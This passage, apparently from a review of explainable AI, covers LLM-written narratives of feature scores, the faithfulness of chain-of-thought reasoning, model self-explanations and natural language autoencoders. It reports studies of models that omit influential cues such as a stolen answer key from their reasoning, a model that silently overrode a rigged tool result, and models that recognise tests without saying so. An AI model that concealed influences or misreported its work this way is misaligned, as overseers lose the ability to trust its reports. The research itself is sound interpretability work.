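Cedro and Martens also print several texts about an applicant with the same age, loan amount and leading scores. One wrongly says that her young age raised the risk. Another describes the effect of her age correctly but wrongly says that renting raised the risk, and it ends by describing a shift towards higher risk, although the model predicted the opposite. XAIstories suggests that the large loan may signal confidence that she can repay. None of the seven metrics can detect such errors, because they don't compare the text with the scores.

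### What readers think of the narratives

People generally like explanations in narrative form. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced XAIstories and tested it in four surveys. In one, 66 members of the public read stories that GPT-4 had written from SHAP scores, and found them convincing 93.2% of the time. They saw the features but not the scores, so they couldn't judge whether a story matched the scores. Among 36 data scientists, who did see the scores, the figure was 77.8%, and five complained that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct. In a sample story, a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", though the data list him as renting.

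A story can be convincing with little evidence behind it. A survey of 82 people used photographs that an image model had misclassified, such as a lighthouse classified as a missile. Blurring a cloud changed the model's answer, and GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring showed that the cloud affected the answer, but not that its resemblance to a trail was the reason. Participants found such stories at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When GPT-4 had no information about which part of the picture had mattered, the figure was still 66.8%.

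The fourth survey tested comprehension. Martens and colleagues gave 68 people questions about credit decisions, half with a story and half with a chart of the scores:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changes to two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

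The first result is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with a summary, so readers could answer by matching one summary to another. The second question tests understanding better, and the gain on it was 16 percentage points. The difference on the third question could be due to chance.

Other studies asked people only for their opinions. In a pilot study, *LLMs for XAI* (2024) found that twelve participants preferred narratives and four preferred charts, while the rest had no preference. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) had seven people rate charts with and without text. Laypeople found text tailored to their background clearer than general text, but the tailoring made little difference to experts.

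In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 128 people rated seven charts and images with and without a language model's explanation. On a five-point scale, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment didn't test whether people actually understood the model. Some of the added trust may have come from other information in the texts. One text, about a faulty circuit board, mentioned that similar images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust such images but doesn't explain anything about that board.

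A narrative may increase confidence even when it was written for a different forecast. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave judges a model's forecasts of a household's electricity use and asked how large the errors would be. Some judges also received a narrative about the forecast, and others received one written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, while accuracy hardly changed.

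In another test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data so that the forecasts were unreliable. The language models acting as judges noticed 30% of the bad forecasts without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives had described the corrupted data as if they made sense. The experiment needs to be repeated with people, but it identifies a risk that satisfaction surveys can't detect.

### Checking a narrative against the scores

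A computer can detect some of these errors. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a second language model to extract from a narrative each feature's rank in importance, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the output. An ordinary program then compares these with the original table. The check found errors in all 60 narratives written from deliberately scrambled scores and wrongly rejected 1 of 53 correct ones.

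The researchers also used it to study how language models handle implausible scores. They reversed the scores' signs, so that scoring goals, for example, would count against a football team, and asked four language models to write narratives. The models changed 15–31% of the signs back. In data about pupils, the models did this most often for past failures, where the reversed sign made the least sense.

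This is a serious fault because an auditor wants to know when a model uses a feature in an absurd way, and a language model is most likely to smooth over those findings. This tendency may also be why one of the texts about the 22-year-old applicant said her youth counted against her.

Repeated checking removes many errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a method that sends each list of errors back to a language model for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 out of 100 after two rounds. The same checker guided the corrections and counted the remaining errors, so the count leaves out any errors it couldn't detect.

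He and Martens then added a second critic, which suggested ways to make the text more coherent. With it, the ranks became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Moving a sentence to improve the flow can change which feature seems most important.

A narrative can pass this check with much of its content untested. The story about the credit applicant would pass because its ranks, directions and values are right, but the check doesn't cover phrases such as "starts by looking at" and "building on that shift", or the reasons a language model adds from general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable assumptions by measuring their perplexity. This worked on individual sentences they had altered by hand, but not reliably on assumptions taken from whole narratives. *Explingo* (2024) uses one language model to grade another's narratives, but both models may treat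 the same unreasonable assumptions as plausible.

In *It's 2025* (Baker, 2025), one language model writes rules in ordinary English, and others follow them to classify each case. People read the same rules that the models use, so there are no scores to translate into prose and possibly misreport. The rules are closer to a set of instructions than a story, though, and a reader still has to assume that the models follow them correctly.

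### Should an explanation connect the facts?

One objection to narratives is that words such as "because", "then" and "as a result" add causal claims that attribution scores give no evidence for. A plain list of scores makes fewer claims, so it can mislead in fewer ways.

Defenders of narratives can reply that readers will connect the items on a list anyway. Pennington and Hastie's jurors supplied almost half of the events in their accounts themselves. Jacovi and colleagues warn that when an explanation leaves out part of the causal chain, people may fill the gap with a wrong assumption. Someone who sees "age 22: −0.12" may take the minus sign to mean that youth counted against the applicant, and could easily think of a reason why.

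The reply shows that a list isn't neutral, but it justifies a connection only if that connection is better than the one readers would have guessed. A language model that draws on common sense may produce the same connection, and readers are likely to believe it because it is part of the explanation. The reversed signs show that common sense can even override the evidence.

The connections a narrative can safely make depend on the evidence behind it. Scores can be compared and added, so they support words like "outweighed" and "together". Words about sequence need evidence about the steps of the calculation, such as the swaps of the loan model's hidden unit. A claim about why young borrowers might be safer needs evidence about the borrowers themselves.

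A narrative can also include what the evidence leaves unexplained. The credit applicant could be told: "The amount you asked for raised the model's estimate of risk. Your age lowered it by almost as much. Renting, the purpose of the loan and your sex each lowered it a little, so together these four outweighed the amount. We don't know why being 22 lowered the estimate." This version is less satisfying than a story about a model that changes its mind, and its last sentence may lead the applicant to ask the lender an awkward question. None of these user studies compared narratives that acknowledge such gaps with narratives that fill them, so they don't show whether acknowledging a gap would stop readers from guessing.

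## Are the accounts that language models give of their own workings true?

Language models can write explanations of both themselves and other models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any model will give reasons for an answer if asked. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a third kind of account by training copies of a language model to describe the original's activations in English. A model generates the words of an explanation in the same way as any other words, so all of these accounts can be fluent without matching what the network computed, even though they seem to come from the best source.

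People make similar mistakes about themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The experimenters could detect this only because they had recorded the original choice. Checking a language model's account likewise requires evidence from outside the account.

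### Written reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the steps can help cause the answer. But the network also computes things it never writes down, and those can affect the answer too.

Researchers can test how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or added mistakes. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, so how much a model's written reasoning matters can depend on the question.

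The hint test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when they added cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. The test now usually works like this:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again and add a cue that points to a different answer.
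3. If the model switches to the answer in the cue, they count the cue as an influence.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The first three steps are an intervention, like changing only the postcode in a loan application, so they give good evidence that the cue changed the answer. Some answers would have changed anyway, though, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

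Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how often two reasoning models mentioned a cue that had influenced their answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit cues more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

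Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They answered 498 questions with six kinds of cue, and 10,276 answers changed to match the cue. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for single models from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of cue made a large difference:

| What the cue claims | Rate of acknowledgement |
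|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer. | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer. | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission. | 79.4% |

Young left out the sixth kind, which only reorders the options, because it rarely changed an answer.

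DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that possible reasons include more explicit cues, changes to the model, and a broader definition of an acknowledgement. When Young rescored the same answers with a method that accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the cues were worded and how acknowledgements were counted.

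*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the hint test will become less useful, because better models follow misleading cues less often and so provide fewer cases to examine. But when researchers reran the test in 2026 on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, every model still followed some misleading cues. Every model's reasoning was also less likely to acknowledge a cue that pointed to the right answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer, possibly because a model can often find a valid argument for a right answer and may then write down that argument and leave out the cue. For many of the newest models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted some acknowledgements.

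People who read only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords related to the cue in 10,506 cases where the cue had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Young found the same pattern and concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. The figures don't establish that, because a final answer is usually short and about the question, so it could leave out the cue without any concealment. Either way, people who read only that answer don't learn about the cue's influence.

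Models can also fail to report an influence that researchers plant in their reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning that told the model to leave something out of its answer, such as any mention of Einstein. Some insertions gave a mild reason, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, while others gave an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. The insertions affected the answers, but the models didn't report this influence.

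Written reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes said yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The paper suggests that an underlying tendency to say yes, or to say no, produced the answers, and that the arguments came afterwards. This happened in up to 13% of cases for some commercial models, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done badly on the hint test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself in this way can still leave out what influenced its answers.

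A model's written reasoning is useful for detecting misconduct even when it is incomplete. If the reasoning mentions a stolen answer key, an overseer has learned something important. But if it mentions no misconduct, that is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

### Explanations on request

An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have caused that answer, so its accuracy depends on how well the model can report what it has already done. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares one such report with the computation. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and traced its answer with an attribution graph. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

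When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and its arithmetic is correct, but it isn't the method shown in the graph, so the explanation is a confabulation. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts by people who carry the 1, and learned to add by predicting the next token correctly. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

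Like the mistaken postcode rule, this explanation is wrong about the method but still predicts the outputs. Mayne and colleagues measured how much models' explanations of themselves help predict their answers. They gave 18 language models descriptions of people or situations and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar case usually differed in one or two features.

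The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average score was 42.8% for questions about diabetes, but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

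Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Gemini 3 instead of Claude 4.5. If explanations helped only by being sensible, the replacements should have helped just as much. They helped slightly less in every family of models. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it could come from general knowledge about how such questions get answered.

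Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the principle it had stated led to the wrong prediction even though it was clear and easy to apply.

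The benefit may be limited to cases that consist of a short list of features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Neither of the two models it tested gave explanations that helped other models predict what would change the behaviour. After training to explain themselves better, the models gave explanations that helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they confidently named specific changes that often did not alter the behaviour. This seriously limits the more hopeful results, because developers most often ask for an explanation when a model behaves unusually.

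### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders don't rely on a model's answer to a question about itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to recover the activation from the description:

1. They run text through the original model and record the list of activations, h, for one token at a middle or late layer.
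2. The first copy, called the activation verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second copy, called the activation reconstructor, reads only this description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the difference between h and ĥ as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

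The quantity to minimise, known as the loss, is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The expression inside the average means the squared differences between matching numbers in the two lists, added up. To make the result easier to read, the researchers report the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The systems for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

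The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. A penalty in the later training discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

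The loan model shows that false explanations can get a perfect score. Its only activation, h, is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose a verbalizer writes "The applicant is a sailor" for 0, "The applicant is a teacher" for 1 and "The applicant is a dentist" for 2. A reconstructor can learn this code and recover h exactly, so the variance explained is 1, even if no applicant has any of these jobs.

Now suppose the verbalizer truthfully writes whether the applicant lives in an affluent postcode. The reconstructor's best guesses are 1.5 for applicants who do and 0.5 for those who don't, and each guess is off by 0.5. The loss is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always guessing the average, so the variance explained is 0.5. The false descriptions score twice as high as the true ones because they carry more information about h.

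Šekrst and Geld make the same point with a single description, which might link an activation to words like "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to identify the activation. The reader wants to know what the activation does, which is the second part of the description, but the reconstructor may not need that part. If the second part does affect the reconstruction ĥ, training rewards it for moving ĥ closer to the activation h, whether or not it is true.

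### The evidence from case studies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer other evidence besides the reconstruction score. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

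The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

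This is good evidence that the description identified something that influences the rhyme. It's weaker evidence about how the model normally chooses a rhyme, because adding a difference to the activation can change the output through a mechanism the network doesn't usually use. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

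In another case, Opus 4.6 gave a false report. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this by showing that an internal feature for "ends in 91", from before the tool ran, affected the answer more than one for "ends in 92" from the tool.

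The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph shows where the answer came from, but we can't tell from it what "deception" in the descriptions corresponded to.

Sometimes the best check on these descriptions is evidence from outside the network, such as the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The message's mention of vodka might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples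 in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a practical test of the method. The company trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an AI agent look for it without access to the training data. The agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

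Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions showed such signs in 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on the company's chat service. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic mostly made the signs rarer, and that steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed them as expected.

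Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might instead reflect something that usually accompanies tests, such as an artificial prompt or a familiar format, and that such a signal would respond to the same changes. The experiments still support the narrower claim that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use in some way.

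### How many of the claims are true?

Claims about the text the model was reading are easier to check. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test of the Opus 4.6 system, specific claims were much less reliable than general ones:

| What the claim is about | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|
| A general theme, such as Korean dynastic records | 64% |
| A named person or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

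Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a reliable test of any one claim. The rate of false claims changed little as training continued.

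All of these figures concern the input text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which readers care about more. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming a finding by another method before fully trusting it. Lin and Chanin (2026) also warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the method can confabulate. The website for that work lets anyone try the method on two open models.

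### Training on false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers tested how much a natural language autoencoder depends on the summaries its training starts from. They trained one in the usual way, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. For a second, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 texts into separate claims and checked each against the text. The study calls claims that passed "plausible", meaning true of the text rather than convincing.

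| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained at the start of reinforcement learning | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims at the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer is rewarded for good reconstructions. By the end of this stage, the second system recovered the activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of the second system's claims were false. The first system's reconstructions improved during this stage, but the share of its claims that were true fell by almost two thirds.

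Training did remove some unwanted material. In another experiment, the researchers ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and this statement disappeared early in reinforcement learning. The descriptions have a maximum length, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to distinguish activations. A false claim that varies with the activation can help distinguish them, so training may not remove it.

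The researchers propose two reasons why false descriptions worked so well. First, the descriptions contained a little truth. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the paragraph about that word matters most for reconstruction. A system that used only this paragraph explained 67% of the variance. Second, the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood stood for, just as it could learn that "dentist" stands for 2.

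These results come from one small, fairly old model, trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used. Even with the usual summaries, its descriptions were far less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 system, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus 4.6 system explained only 61% of the variance, less than either Qwen system, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more accurate descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a 2026 paper on checking such descriptions, nevertheless calls this score the main criterion users apply.

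Researchers have begun to change how these systems are trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of giving a single best guess. This kept the gains in useful information on three families of models and slowed the growth of confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and let the system draw on several layers and tokens at once. They also found that the system improves at every auditing task at first but can get worse at some with long training.

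### Using the text as a hypothesis

A readable description can carry information about a model, a chain of thought can improve the model's answer, and an explanation can help people predict its next answer, all without being true as a reader would understand them. These accounts can suggest what to test, but evidence that they are true has to come from the tests.

The way to test a model's account of itself depends on what the account claims. If a language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income was too low, someone can raise the income in the application and run the model again to see whether it still refuses. Testing a claim about a step inside the network requires intervening on that step. Testing a claim about where a behaviour came from may require examining the training data, as it did with the replies in Russian.

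Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's advice to confirm findings by other methods is hardest to follow for hidden goals and strategic deception, which are among the things the descriptions are supposed to reveal. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a test model and check whether it shows up in the descriptions, but nobody knows in advance whether a model on the market has one. An investigator who reads that such a model is hiding something can still work out how it would behave if that were true, and look for cases in which a model with nothing to hide would behave differently.

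## How can we tell whether a person has understood?

An explanation can be true and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do next. To test whether people have understood an explanation, researchers ask them directly, ask them to predict the model's outputs, or check whether they get better at a task such as reading a scan.

These measures can give different results for the same person. A loan officer who believes the mistaken postcode rule may feel sure of it and correctly predict the decision on every real application. The same officer may still be wrong about a made-up applicant who has the postcode but neither a home nor a job. Even knowing the true rule may not help the officer spot borrowers who will default.

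### What people say they understand

The easiest method is to ask people. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed a questionnaire with ten statements, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations." People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the total divided by 50. A doctor used it to rate a heart disease risk calculator, and the ratings totaled 43, a score of 0.86. To complete the questionnaire, the doctor did not have to predict the calculator's result for a patient.

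Research on trust in AI relies heavily on surveys and questionnaires. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust this way. The rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as helicopters, zips and cylinder locks. The ratings were fairly high. Participants then had to explain step by step how a device worked, and their ratings fell. They fell further after a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. After reading an expert's explanation, participants judged that their initial understanding had been shallow. This overestimation is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

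The illusion affects beliefs about mechanisms and natural processes, but usually not knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. One likely reason is that people picture what a device does and mistake this for knowing how its parts do it. They can make the same mistake about an AI model. Someone who reads that the loan model considers jobs and homes may feel that they know the rule until they are asked what the model would decide for an applicant with a home and no job. Michael Chromik and colleagues found the illusion in people who had read explanations of a model that predicts loan defaults. The participants drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single decisions.

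People fill out most questionnaires before they have tried to use what they read, when the illusion of understanding is strongest. Their answers show whether they are satisfied with an explanation, which is different from whether they understand it.

### A fair test of prediction

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output, and predicts what the output will be after a change to the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first such tests designed to isolate the effect of the explanations. Their forward test had four steps:

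1. Participants study 16 examples. They see each input, the right answer and the model's output, but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In both, participants see an input, the model's output and an altered copy of the input, and they predict the model's output for the copy. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original output. The gain in accuracy from the first round to the second is the estimated effect of the explanations.

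When a test asks people to predict a model's output, an explanation can ruin it by giving away the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the probability that the model assigns to its prediction, so anyone who sees it next to the test input can read off the output. Three earlier studies tested participants on the same inputs that the explanations covered. Hase and Bansal used separate inputs for the explanations and the test, and in their counterfactual test the explanations concerned only outputs that participants already knew.

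People can also predict a model's output correctly by knowing the subject instead of the model. Most readers can tell whether a film review is favourable, and a good model will usually give the same answer. The researchers therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on about half of them, and a participant who always gave the true answer would score about 50%.

Their design still does not account for the effect of practice. By the second round, participants have studied the examples twice and practised on the questions, so some might improve without any explanation. A separate control group that repeats every step without explanations would measure this improvement. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% in the group with explanations and from 65% to 71% in the control group, the explanations account for 4 of the 10 percentage points gained.

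### Early results

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME scores, rules, similar known cases, step-by-step changes that would reverse the output, or a combination of all four.

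LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Showing similar cases raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No other gain was distinguishable from zero. Participants gave the combination some of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points.

This is weak evidence for any one method, because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Their finding about ratings matters more. When participants rated an explanation of a film review 5 out of 7 instead of 4, their chance of a correct prediction could have been anywhere from 3 percentage points lower to about 5 higher.

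One explanation failed because it covered too few cases. The model had classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the explanation was a rule that this word was enough for a positive classification. The altered review had different words in place of "bittersweet" and two others, and the model classified it as negative. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't help anyone predict the change.

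In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists read charts from explanation tools, including SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools seemed to lead them to judge quickly whether a model was sound, based on a superficial story about the data.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a much larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its estimates. Predicting the model and using it well turned out to be separate skills. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much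 to take in.

### Which kind of explanation works best?

Greta Warren and colleagues found a similar difference between satisfaction and prediction. They had 127 people learn about a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations, for instance that a man would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read causal ones, for instance that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. A control group read descriptions without explanations. People found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more, but both kinds led to equally accurate predictions, which were better than the control group's.

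People may like explanations that refer to a purpose even more than counterfactual ones. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 traffic scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. "The car stopped to avoid hitting pedestrians" would be an explanation by purpose, while "it wouldn't have stopped if nobody had been crossing" would be a counterfactual one. Raters preferred explanations by purpose, and the best predictor of an explanation's rating was how strongly it seemed to refer to a purpose. People mentioned mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

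If a car compares the likely results of stopping and driving on, describing its purpose can fairly summarize the calculation. The loan model makes no such comparison, so it would be false to tell an applicant, "The model approved you to reward your hard work." The explanation might please the applicant, but we couldn't tell from a high rating that it was false.

Readers also differ in which explanations they prefer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation in written scenarios about loans, medical diagnoses and other decisions. The preferred style depended on the situation as well as the person. Contrasts were neither the most popular style nor the easiest to understand overall, although Miller's survey had led many researchers to expect that people would favour them.

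Prediction tests haven't produced a single winner either. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two ways of summarising a whole model. One group saw weights, which are numbers to multiply the features by. Another saw rules, in the form of a decision tree with thresholds. A third saw a mixture. In all, 340 people made 40 predictions about a model that classified either wines or mushrooms, then tried 40 times to reverse its output by changing one feature. In some trials they could see the explanation, and in others they had to remember it. These were the largest differences between weights and rules:

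| Test | Correct with weights | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict the output for wines, explanation from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Reverse the output for wines | 43.6% | 26.8% |

The rules suited the mushrooms, whose features were less regularly related to the right answer, but they were harder to remember than weights. Without the rules in view, accuracy fell by 11 points for wines and 15 for mushrooms, while people who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. A bank clerk who can consult the rules may therefore need a different explanation from an applicant who hears them once over the telephone.

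Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so the results don't show how much either format helps compared with none. The participants were also a select group, because another 300 people, nearly half of all volunteers, failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part.

### Correct explanations, wrong conclusions

A faithful explanation can fail to improve many readers' understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on a simulated AI. The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they knew which explanations were correct. Each input was a jagged line, which the AI put in class A if one particular stretch contained a peak and in class B if that stretch contained a valley. Shading showed which stretch mattered but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, so the shading alone didn't reveal the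 class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

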